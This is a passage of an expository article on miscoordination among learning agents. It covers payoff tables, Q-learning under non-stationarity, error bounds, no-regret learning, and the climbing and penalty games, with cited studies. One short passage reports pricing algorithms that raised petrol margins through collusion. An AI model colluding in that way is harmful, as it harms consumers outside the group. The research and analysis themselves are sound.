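# Miscoordination among interacting AI systems and the cost of assuming independence

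## Games, learning agents and the assumption of independence

Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal, or nearly share one, fail to reach the best result open to them together. An agent is any system that observes something, chooses actions and works towards a goal, such as a trading program, the software of a driverless car or a language model with access to tools. Engineers mostly build and test agents one at a time, as if everything else, including other agents, would carry on unchanged while the agent learns and acts. Game theory and reinforcement learning help to explain when that assumption does harm. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward.

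Take two cars that meet on a narrow road without markings. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass. If not, they block each other. A payoff table gives the result of every combination, with car A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither side of the road is better, and testing either car on an empty road would find no fault. But if each car tosses its own coin to choose a side, the two pass safely with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½.

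A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. On this road, a policy is just a probability of keeping left, p for car A and q for car B, and the cars pass with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two cars that each keep left 90% of the time (p = q = 0.9) pass 82% of the time. If one of them instead meets a car that keeps right 90% of the time, they pass only 18% of the time.

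An agent's best response is the policy that does best for it given what the others do. For example, the best response to a car that usually keeps left is to always keep left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the same condition in terms of learning, that one more step of improvement on any single agent's policy would change nothing. The road example has three equilibria: both cars keep left, both keep right, or both toss fair coins. Tossing coins is an equilibrium because every policy passes half the time against a fair coin, so neither car can do better by changing its policy alone, and both keep getting half of what they could.

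The road is a common-interest game, one in which all agents receive the same payoff from every outcome. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two agents who both want a prize only one can win have symmetric preferences, not identical ones, while teammates who win or lose together have identical ones. In a mixed-motive game, interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. A designer needs to know little about the opponent in a two-player zero-sum game because, as Hammond and colleagues note, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the other side does. On the road, a car acting alone can guarantee itself an expected payoff of only one half, by tossing a coin.

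### Learning from reward

The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. The rules that set the rewards and probabilities do not change over time. A discount factor, usually written γ, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

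Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 0.976. The value of the left-hand cell is 0.857.

A reinforcement learner does not know the 0.8. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in state s, and after each step that earns reward r and leads to a new state s′ it applies the rule

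Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α sets how far one experience moves the estimate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the estimates start at zero and α is 0.1, the first successful step out of the middle cell lifts its entry to 0.1 and a second lifts it to 0.19, while a failed step pulls it back a little. With enough trials of every action, and an α that shrinks slowly enough, the estimates converge on the true values.

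The failures could instead come from a second agent that sometimes blocks the first. The model then becomes a Markov game, in which each agent has its own actions and its own reward, and both the rewards and the next state depend on what every agent does. As long as the second agent blocks one step in five, the first agent's experience is unchanged and its estimates are right. If the second agent learns to block four steps in five, the true value of the middle cell becomes 0.714, and the first agent's estimate of 0.976 is out of date. This change over time in the environment that an agent experiences is called non-stationarity, and here it occurs because another agent is learning. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a basic difficulty of the whole field, since every improvement in one agent's policy alters the experience of all the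 others.

An independent learner learns only from its own actions and rewards, and treats all other agents as part of the environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this the "solipsistic view" and tested it on a simple football game played on a four-by-five grid. One Q-learner trained for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. It then won 99.4% of its completed games against a random player, 26.1% against a simple hand-written one, and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. Treating the opponent as fixed was not the only cause of these losses. Q-learning also looks for policies without randomness, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. A variant that planned for the opponent's most damaging reply, and could randomise, won 35% of its games against its own challenger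 after the same training against random play.

### Three simplifications under one name

"Independence assumption" can mean any of three things, and an argument against one of them may leave the other two untouched.

The strategic assumption is that other agents' policies are fixed. A shop's pricing program relies on this assumption when it fits its prices to a rival's as though the rival's program had stopped learning. According to Garrido-Merchán, the assumption is correct for opponents whose policies are frozen, but incorrect for a training run in which all the agents change at once.

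The environmental assumption is that the world does not respond to an agent's own policy. A navigation app makes this assumption when it sends thousands of drivers down an empty side street as though the street would stay empty. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises this design habit, using Littman's earlier term "solipsistic".

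The statistical assumption is that agents' choices and errors are uncorrelated. Someone who asks three copies of a model to check a sum and then multiplies their error rates together is making this assumption. Suppose two cars meet on a road, and each keeps left exactly half the time. If each driver tosses a separate coin, the cars pass safely half the time. If both follow the same toss, they always pass, and if one follows it and the other does the opposite, they never do. Each car's individual record is identical in all three cases, so testing the cars separately could not distinguish them. The usual formula for the expected payoff of a set of policies multiplies the agents' probabilities. Garrido-Merchán observes that this is legitimate only because each agent draws its action privately, which is a fact about the sampling code and not about the game. There is particular reason to doubt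 independence in software. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances, and that agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages.

Two frozen copies of the same model satisfy the strategic assumption but can badly violate the statistical one. A recommendation system may violate the environmental assumption even when no other learning program is present, because its users change their habits.

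Designers have decent reasons for assuming independence. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three robots with six actions each have 216 combinations at every step, and ten such robots have about 60 million, but ten independent learners need to compare only six actions each. Du and colleagues call independent learning a naive way round the problem, and report that performance suffers because the method ignores non-stationarity. They also note an argument that growing populations can help under certain conditions, because other learners push each agent out of behaviors it would otherwise have settled into. Independence also doesn't require designers to know the other agents' rewards and policies, which a competitor is unlikely to share, or to have a central controller, which may not exist in traffic. Independent learning also often works in practice.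 Littman conceded that training two Q-learners against each other had no mathematical justification, but cited researchers who had reported "amazing success" with it.

Testing follows the same pattern as training. Scoring one system on a fixed set of tasks is easy and repeatable, but when a system is tested alongside others, its score depends on which others are present. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact.

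### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination arises when agents have a clear common objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. It is measured by the gap between the outcome they get and the best they could have achieved. The definition starts from identical goals, but Hammond and colleagues extend it to cases with a large element of common interest, such as two cars on one road, where a collision would harm both far more than either could gain from risky overtaking.

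They use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive game where one agent could be made better off without making another worse off, which economists call an outcome off the Pareto frontier. This includes a depleted fishery and a lawsuit that both sides would have done better to settle. Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group do not want, typically in markets. Their example is German petrol retailing, where margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms.

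They expect miscoordination, conflict and collusion to fare differently as AI improves. Agents that share a goal and can talk can easily coordinate if one announces its action and the rest adapt to it. The leader has no reason to lie, and the followers have no reason to deviate. On the narrow road, a single honest message raises the success rate from one half to one. Miscoordination remains when a message would arrive too late or use too many resources, or when nobody realises in time that there is something to agree on, as when an ambulance approaches two driving agents trained on different national rules. Greater capability should make these failures less common. It won't necessarily reduce conflict or collusion, because agents that pursue their own objectives more competently can make the outcome worse.

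Mixed-motive games belong to the same subject because an agent built and judged on its own does damage in them too, by a different route. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's action is fixed at cooperation, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B's action is fixed at defection, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection gives A the higher reward in both cases, so an independent learner that perfectly maximizes its own reward will learn to defect, and so will its partner. When A switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperating partner, it gains 2 and reduces its partner's reward by 3. The partner's loss is an externality, an effect of one agent's action on others that does not enter that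 agent's own reward, and neither A's training nor its test scores will reflect it.

The strategic assumption does not cause defection in a game that the agents play only once, since an agent with perfect knowledge of its partner would also defect. The assumption matters when they play repeatedly, because A's choice in one round could change what B does in later rounds, and an agent that treats B as fixed cannot take this into account. The designer's problem starts earlier, with judging each agent by its own reward.

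### Three kinds of loss

How much independence costs depends on where the learners end up, and they can go wrong in three distinct ways.

Learning agents may never settle on fixed actions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. At every combination one player would rather switch, so learners that always take the action that looks best cycle through the four combinations for as long as training lasts. Garrido-Merchán warns that a flat learning curve in such a run is a sign of cycling, though an engineer might read it as convergence. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, which a learner without randomness cannot represent. Because the game is zero-sum, cycling does not reduce the players' combined payoff, but it would on the narrow road. Suppose the cars start on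 mismatched sides and each then plays the best response to the other's last move. Both switch at once and mismatch again, so they block each other forever, whereas cars choosing sides at random would pass half the time. If only one car had adjusted, they would have passed at the next attempt.

Learning agents may also settle on a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. If both choose the stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Both choosing the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the hare, but the second gives the pair a total of 6 instead of 8, and neither hunter can do better by switching alone. Littman described a related problem in paired Q-learners, which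 can "lock up" at a point where both stop learning too early.

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and it gives the two agents 2 points in total, whereas mutual cooperation would give them 6. A better learning algorithm might break the cycle on the road or lead the hunters to choose the stag, but here it would only bring the agents to mutual defection sooner. Someone has to change the game to recover the missing 4 points, for instance by charging each agent for the harm it does to the other.

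## When other agents can be treated as a fixed environment

An agent whose partners have stopped learning faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Take a Markov game and freeze every policy except that of one agent, i. In state s the others now choose their combined action, written a₋ᵢ, with fixed probabilities π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s). Agent i then has a Markov decision process of its own, whose transition probabilities and rewards are averages over what the others might do:

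Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over every combination of the others' actions. The result is exact. Garrido-Merchán shows that the best policy in the averaged process is agent i's best response to the frozen policies. Q-learning will find this policy given enough experience.

Suppose two other agents stand in the three-cell corridor, where entering the right-hand cell earns 1 and γ is 0.9. One blocks the learner on 10% of steps and the other on 20%. If they block independently, the learner leaves the middle cell with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the cell is worth 0.963. If the first agent blocks only when the second does too, the learner gets through 80% of the time and the cell is worth 0.976. Q-learning arrives at the right value in both cases because the learner's own experience reflects the correlation.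 An engineer who estimated each agent's blocking rate separately and multiplied the chances of getting past each one would get the second case wrong. The learner therefore needs the strategic assumption but not the statistical one, as long as the others' random choices are not also correlated with its own.

A frozen policy can have a memory. Tit-for-tat, a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies the other player's previous move. An agent facing it can treat its own last action as the state, which makes the problem a Markov decision process with two states. Garrido-Merchán solves it for a discount factor of γ = 0.6 and finds that the best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 7.81, against 7.5 for constant cooperation and 6.5 for constant defection. At γ = 0.8 constant cooperation is better, with 15 against 13.9 for alternating. If the partner's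 memory holds something the learner cannot see, such as a private count of past offences, the problem is still a single-agent one, but it becomes partially observable and the learner has to infer the hidden part from its history.

### How the error grows when the others change

Partners that are still learning violate the strategic assumption, but perhaps only slightly. How much the violation can matter depends on the discount factor γ and three other quantities, R, d and c. R is the largest possible reward in one step, and the smallest is 0. The shift d is how far the others' joint policy has moved in total variation, meaning the largest change in the probability of any set of joint actions. With a shift of 0.01, the others need to act differently on only one step in a hundred. The coupling c limits how much the others' actions affect agent i. In any state, and for any action agent i takes,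 their actions can change its reward by at most cR and the probability of any set of next states by at most c.

Let agent i keep one policy throughout, and let D be the largest difference, over all states, between that policy's value before and after the others change. Three effects contribute to D:

- The immediate reward moves by at most cdR.
- The probabilities of the next states move by at most cd. A state is worth between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so this contributes at most γcdR/(1 − γ).
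- The next states have themselves changed in value, by at most D, which counts for γD after discounting.

The first two effects add up to cdR/(1 − γ). Hence D ≤ cdR/(1 − γ) + γD, and so

D ≤ cdR/(1 − γ)².

With c = 1, d = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 1, and the maximum possible value is 10. A change in one action out of a hundred can therefore reduce the agent's value by a tenth of the maximum. The bound is nearly attainable. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step until its partner first slips, and nothing from then on. The value is 10 if the partner never slips and 9.08 if it slips on 1% of steps. If each slip removed only that step's reward, the value would be 9.9.

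The bound is larger for more patient agents. As a share of the largest possible value, it is cd/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the same shift of one in a hundred allows the agent to lose everything. Having more partners also raises the bound. If ten partners each shift by 0.01 independently, their joint policy can shift by 0.096, and at γ = 0.9 the bound rises to 9.6 out of 10. In many problems the true loss is far smaller than the bound. When the blocker in the corridor went from blocking one step in five to blocking four in five, the middle cell lost 0.26 of its value, while the formula with c = 1 allows a loss of 60, which is too large to be informative.

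The bound applies to a policy that the agent keeps. The agent's loss from not learning a new policy is at most 2D, because its old policy may have lost up to D and the best alternative may have gained up to D.

Treating other agents as fixed can be harmless when coupling is weak. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the value changes by at most 1 out of 10 even if the others change their policies completely (d = 1). A home battery is in roughly this position if its neighbours can move the price it sells at by 1%. But c measures the combined effect of all the others. If every battery in the country runs the same program and sells at the same moment, the price may collapse, even though no single neighbour could have moved it. The formula also uses the coupling in the worst state, so a warehouse robot that seldom meets another has a coupling of 1 if it can get stuck behind one.

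### Independent Q-learning

The simplest way to train a group of agents is to have each one run its own copy of Q-learning at the same time. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used such independent agents as a benchmark for agents that shared information. Sharing experience or learned policies sped up learning but required communication. On joint tasks, agents that worked as partners significantly outperformed independent agents, though they sometimes learned more slowly at the start.

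*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes the method for agents that each see only part of the world. Each agent keeps one estimate for every combination of its own history and its next action. At every step it usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, adds that action and its new observation to its history, and applies the Q-learning rule with histories in place of states. The other agents still affect the result because the reward depends on everyone's actions. Amato explains that each estimate averages over the actions the others took during training when this agent tried that action. This average is correct if the other agents' behavior is fixed.

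If the other agents are learning, the average describes how they used to behave. Suppose car A has learned that car B keeps left 90% of the time, so A values left at 0.9 and right at 0.1. B then switches to always keeping right. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each blocked meeting multiplies A's estimate for left by 0.9, so left looks worse than right only after 21 blocked meetings, unless A happens to try right sooner. B is blocked in the same meetings and lowers its own estimate for right, so it may have switched back to left by the time A changes sides.

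Modern versions replace the table with a neural network and train it on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* that old data in the buffer were collected while the other agents followed their old policies. If half of A's buffer dates from when B kept left 90% of the time and half from when B kept left 10% of the time, the samples show B keeping left half the time, which it never did. Both sides of the road then look equally good to A.

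Amato reports that some early researchers switched replay off because agents performed better without it. Another reason Amato gives for the trouble is that agents drawing separately from their own buffers learn from different episodes, so their policies change in response to different events. One remedy is for every agent to index its buffer by episode and time step and use the same random seed, so that they all replay the same moments together. The data they replay are still as old as before.

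Exploration adds noise even when every agent has learned the right policy. If ten agents each choose at random on 5% of steps, the chance that at least one is exploring on a given step is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. At least one of any agent's nine partners is exploring on 37% of steps. In a task that gives a reward only when all ten agents act correctly, a fully trained team could fail on up to 40% of steps, and every agent would attribute the failures to its own correct action. Partners' random moves can even make the best joint action look like the worst, as in a payoff table known as the climbing game.

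Agents can take turns learning so that each one can correctly treat the others as fixed while it learns. One agent learns a best response while the rest keep their policies unchanged, then the next one learns. Amato notes that for a team with a shared reward, this leads to a local optimum, a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing only its own part. The agents have to communicate to agree on whose turn it is, and only one can learn at a time.

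### Cycles, and what no learning rule can guarantee

In matching pennies, players who respond only to each other's last move cycle endlessly. A longer memory or a smaller learning rate need not make them settle. In fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has shown heads or tails and plays the best response to that record. Garrido-Merchán starts the two players with records that lead both to show tails. The player who wants the coins to match wins, until the other has seen enough tails to switch to heads. The matcher then loses, but its own record is still mostly tails, so it takes some time to switch too. This pattern repeats in runs of growing length. After 20,000 rounds each player has shown heads 50.25% of the time, very close to the equilibrium of one half, but in every round an informed opponent could have beaten either player with certainty. The policy an engineer would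 save at the end of training is therefore maximally exploitable, even though the average play approaches equilibrium.

Smaller steps slow the players' spiral away from equilibrium but do not reverse it. Let x and y measure how far the matcher and the other player lean towards heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the matcher's expected payoff is xy and the other player's is −xy. If each follows the slope of its own payoff with step size η, then x changes by ηy and y by −ηx, and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the players are 2.7 times as far from equilibrium after 200 steps, unless they reach the limits of −1 or 1 first. Garrido-Merchán describes a correction in which each player computes its slope at the point to which an ordinary step would have taken the pair.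 In this game, the distance then shrinks to 37% of its starting value over the same 200 steps.

No correction of this kind works for every game. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that a large class of learning rules must fail in some games. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that an agent uses its own payoffs and what it sees the others do, but not the others' payoffs. Most independent learners meet this condition. In Garrido-Merchán's statement of the theorem, no uncoupled rule that is deterministic, runs in continuous time and responds only to the current state of play can converge to the Nash equilibrium of every game, even within a family of similar games that each have exactly one. The rules fail because no single agent has all the payoffs needed to compute the equilibrium, although the agents have them collectively.

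The theorem rules out a single rule that works in every game, but a given rule can still work in many games. Rules that use memory and some randomness can also do more. Garrido-Merchán cites later work by Hart and Mas-Colell on agents that move in rounds. Remembering two rounds is enough to guarantee that play reaches an equilibrium in every game that has one without randomised actions, provided agents may also act at random. Remembering one round is not enough. Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Two cars on the narrow road that follow this rule will lock into a working convention after ten meetings on average. The rule relies on agents happening to choose equilibrium actions twice in a row, so with ten agents, six actions each and a single equilibrium,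 the wait would be on the order of 10¹⁵ rounds. This approach fails for games like matching pennies, whose only equilibrium requires random actions. No uncoupled rule with a finite memory makes the agents' probabilities converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

Learners can get a weaker guarantee under much milder conditions. An agent's regret is how much more reward it would have received by playing the best single action throughout, against the moves the others actually made. A no-regret rule drives average regret per round to zero whatever the others do, so the guarantee holds even if their policies change. One such rule, multiplicative weights, keeps a running total of the reward each action would have received and chooses actions with weights that grow exponentially with those totals. Its total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the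 rounds halves the bound on average regret. When all agents use no-regret rules, their long-run play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play that no agent could improve on by committing in advance to a single action.

That is a modest standard. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players always show the same shape as each other, and each shape comes up a third of the time. They always tie, and neither could do better by always playing one shape. But a player who switched to paper whenever it was about to show rock would gain a third of a point per round. Garrido-Merchán uses a gap of this size to correct the common claim that self-play reaches a correlated equilibrium, a stricter standard that also rules out gains from such switches. To meet it, learners need a rule that also drives the regret from these switches to zero. Even the stricter standard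 permits poor results. For example, two cars that toss separate coins forever have no regret on average, but they block each other half the time.

Calculating regret also means holding the other agents' moves fixed, as if they would not have reacted to different play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat soon faces nothing but defection. Defecting is the best fixed reply to that record, so the agent's average regret tends to zero, even though it earns 1 per round where steady cooperation would have earned 3. Opponent-shaping methods account for the partner's reactions.

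### Where independent learners converge

Some games have a potential, which is a number attached to every outcome that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. In any common-interest game, the shared payoff is a potential. The prisoner's dilemma also has one, which is 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. If learners in such a game change actions one at a time, and only to improve their own payoffs, each change raises the potential, so they can't cycle. Matching pennies has no potential. Players can cycle through its four outcomes with whoever switches gaining 2 each time, so a potential would have to rise by 8 by the time play returned to the starting outcome, where its value must be the same as before.

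A Markov potential game extends this to games with states, with whole policies in place of actions and long-run values in place of payoffs. Here independent policy gradient, in which each agent adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own reward, converges to a Nash equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Garrido-Merchán calls this the largest class of general Markov games known to have such a strong guarantee, and says it includes tasks with a common reward and tasks that add to the common reward a private term that depends only on the state and the agent's own action, such as a fuel cost. However, if actions also affect the state, the second kind of task may no longer have a potential, because one agent's behaviour can change how often another incurs its private term.

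The equilibrium that independent learners are guaranteed to reach can still be a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is highest at mutual defection, so they reliably end up there. Learners that take large steps can also behave chaotically, even in congestion games, which have a potential.

Teams with a common reward have a further reason to use policy gradients. Amato describes a 2000 result by Peshkin and colleagues showing that the direction that most improves the team's reward splits into one piece per agent, which each agent can estimate from its own actions, its own observations and the shared reward. If each agent follows its own piece, the combined update is the same as a central optimiser would make, and the agents converge to a local optimum. This holds only if all the agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same episodes. Independent Q-learning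 has no comparable guarantee, and Amato says it is still unknown which assumptions would give it one.

Independent learning has done better than the theory would suggest. The best-known case is independent PPO, in which each agent runs proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in any single update. De Witt and colleagues tested it in 2020 and Yu and colleagues in 2022, and Amato reports that versions of it outperformed many leading methods designed for multiple agents. Discouraging large changes may be part of the reason, since the other agents then face only a small shift d from one update to the next.

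Researchers have since found that independent training differs less from its main alternative than they expected. The alternative gives each agent a centralised critic, a value estimate that uses all agents' information during training and that the agents discard afterwards. Amato writes that the two approaches are the same in theory under mild assumptions, and that in experiments they often perform similarly, with the centralised version sometimes worse because it has too much information to handle. A critic that relies on the true state of the world can also mislead agents that will never see that state.

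The standard implementations of independent PPO, including those that produced the high scores, train one network on every agent's experience and let all the agents use it. Amato therefore does not count them as decentralised, though he says versions with separate networks can also perform well. As in most methods called independent, the agents also all learn by the same algorithm on the same schedule. The benchmarks show that independent learners can form a good team when one developer trains them together, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that meets another company's agent, which learns by a different method on a different schedule.

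### Map size and crowding

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) examined when independent Q-learning works. Agents moved on a square grid towards a single goal, losing 0.005 points per step and gaining 1 on arrival. The grids were 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide, and agents filled between 3% and 50% of the cells, which gave 19 combinations with 2 to 288 agents. Each combination ran 50 times for up to 1,500 episodes. Yamaguchi measured success as the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal, and stability by how much the learners' prediction errors varied during training, since predictions should keep going wrong if the other agents keep changing.

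Yamaguchi distinguishes three regimes. On small, sparse maps, the agents coordinated and training was stable. In an intermediate band, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed. On large or crowded maps, success fell close to zero and did not recover. The number of agents alone does not explain the difference. Sixteen agents on a grid 16 cells wide converged quickly, while coordination among 18 agents on a grid 24 cells wide kept collapsing and recovering, even though they were only half as dense. On the most crowded maps, by Yamaguchi's account, the other agents' behaviour drifted less, and the main problem was noise in the learning updates rather than the assumption that other agents are fixed.

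The measurements are open to doubt. An episode stops once the group's total reward reaches 0.8 times the number of agents. For a group of 18, that is 14.4 points, which 16 or 17 arrivals can supply. If the same rule applied in the tests, large groups would have failed only because the episode ended before the last agents arrived. The stability measure is also hard to interpret, because the main text places the stable regime on small maps but the appendix reports that prediction errors varied more on small maps than on large ones.

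Yamaguchi's agents were also only partly separate learners. They shared one network and one replay buffer, and the network could identify which agent it was controlling only by a label attached to that agent's observations. On the two smaller grid sizes, the three regimes disappeared when Yamaguchi removed the labels. Success no longer varied with density, neither stable nor intermittent coordination appeared, and the learning updates became larger and noisier. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift, and that removing those differences eliminates it.

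That claim goes further than the experiment allows. Without labels every agent follows the same policy, but the policy still changes throughout training, so each agent's environment changes with it. The argument in the appendix shows that all agents face the same environment as one another, but not that this environment stays fixed during training. Removing the labels also takes away the agents' simplest way of adopting different roles, which could have ended coordination even without drift. A more direct test would keep the labels, give each agent its own network, and freeze all but one of the networks partway through training. If the others' learning destabilises the remaining agent, its prediction errors should then settle.

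## Why independent learners avoid the best joint action

Agents that share every reward can learn steadily, settle on an equilibrium and still earn far less than they could. The usual example is the climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the cell where their choices meet:

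| | Column agent plays 1 | Column agent plays 2 | Column agent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play action 1, which gives each of them 11. It is an equilibrium because an agent that switches while the other does not gets 0 or −30. The only other equilibrium without randomised actions is for both to play action 2, which gives each of them 7.

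Early in training neither agent has a settled policy, so each faces a partner that chooses roughly at random. The row agent's estimate for each action is then the average payoff in that row, which is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 for action 1, −5.67 for action 2 and 1.67 for action 3. The column agent's estimates are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore move towards action 3 and away from the only joint action worth 11.

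Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) trace what happens next in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Once the column agent nearly always plays 3, the row agent earns 6 from action 2 and only 5 from action 3, so it switches to action 2. The column agent then does the same, earning 7 instead of 6, and neither agent can gain by switching alone. Exploration delays even this modest improvement. If the column agent acts at random on a share ε of steps, action 2 is worth 6 − 11.67ε to the row agent and action 3 is worth 5 − 3.33ε, so the row agent switches only when ε falls below 12%. The column agent switches only when the row agent explores on less than 8% of steps.

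An agent prefers action 1 only if it is fairly sure that its partner will also play 1. Suppose the partner plays 1 with probability p and otherwise plays 3. The row agent gets 11p from action 1 and 5(1 − p) from action 3, so action 1 is better when p exceeds 5/16, or 31%. If the partner otherwise plays 2, action 1 is worth 11p − 30(1 − p) and action 3 is worth 0, so p must exceed 30/41, or 73%. If the partner splits its other choices evenly between 2 and 3, the threshold is 61%, and a partner choosing at random plays 1 only 33% of the time. Once both agents have learned to play 1, however, they are unlikely to switch, because each would still prefer action 1 even if the other acted at random on half of all steps.

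Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. An agent undervalues an action that is best when its partner chooses the right action, because it averages the payoff over the many cases where the partner chooses a wrong one. These averages are accurate for a partner that acts at random, but the agent wrongly assumes that the partner's policy will stay the same. The partner would also gain from playing 1 if it could rely on the agent to do so too.

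An agent that can observe its partner's choices still faces this difficulty. Claus and Boutilier distinguished independent learners from joint-action learners. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2023) describes joint-action learners as agents that know other agents exist and can observe their actions. A joint-action learner can fill in all nine cells of the table correctly. But it controls only its own action, and if it weights each cell by how often the partner has played that column, it arrives at the same −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Nguyen and colleagues cite Claus and Boutilier among several studies in which independent learners coordinated poorly in complex or noisy settings. They also credit Claus and Boutilier with observing that agents cannot always distinguish randomness in the environment from a partner's exploration.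 A joint-action learner has an advantage there because it sees which action its partner took.

### Results on the climbing and penalty games

Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has an adjustable punishment k, which is zero or negative:

| | Column agent plays 1 | Column agent plays 2 | Column agent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays 1 | k | 0 | 10 |
| Row agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row agent plays 3 | 10 | 0 | k |

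Against a random partner, actions 1 and 3 each have an expected payoff of (k + 10)/3, and action 2 has an expected payoff of 2/3. Action 2 therefore looks best when k is below −8.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer et al., 2020) reports results for nine algorithms on both games, in episodes of 25 steps. The highest possible score per episode is 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. In the penalty game with k = 0, all nine algorithms reached 250, within rounding error. With k at −25, −50, −75 or −100, all nine scored about 50, the total for a pair that settles for 2 points a step. In the climbing game, most algorithms averaged 175 over five runs, or 7 points a step. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, 195.

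The runs behind that average of 195 differed widely. Papoudakis and colleagues report a spread of 67.82, which they label a 95% confidence interval. If it is actually a standard deviation, it exactly matches two runs at 275, one at 175 and two at 125. In that case, two pairs of independent learners found the best joint action and two pairs never got beyond 5 points a step. Four of the other algorithms, including independent PPO, earned 175 in every run.

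General-purpose exploration does not seem to help. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried one method that adds noise to the agents' estimates and another that coordinates exploration through a shared hidden variable. Both earned 175 in the climbing game, and 50 in the penalty game whenever k was −25 or lower. Trying action 1 more often helps little if the partner usually plays the wrong action and the agent counts every attempt.

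### Giving less weight to bad outcomes

Several repairs replace the strategic assumption with a more hopeful one, that the partner will eventually learn to play its part. The simplest is distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000. It raises an estimate after a better outcome and never lowers it:

Q(s, a) ← max { Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) }.

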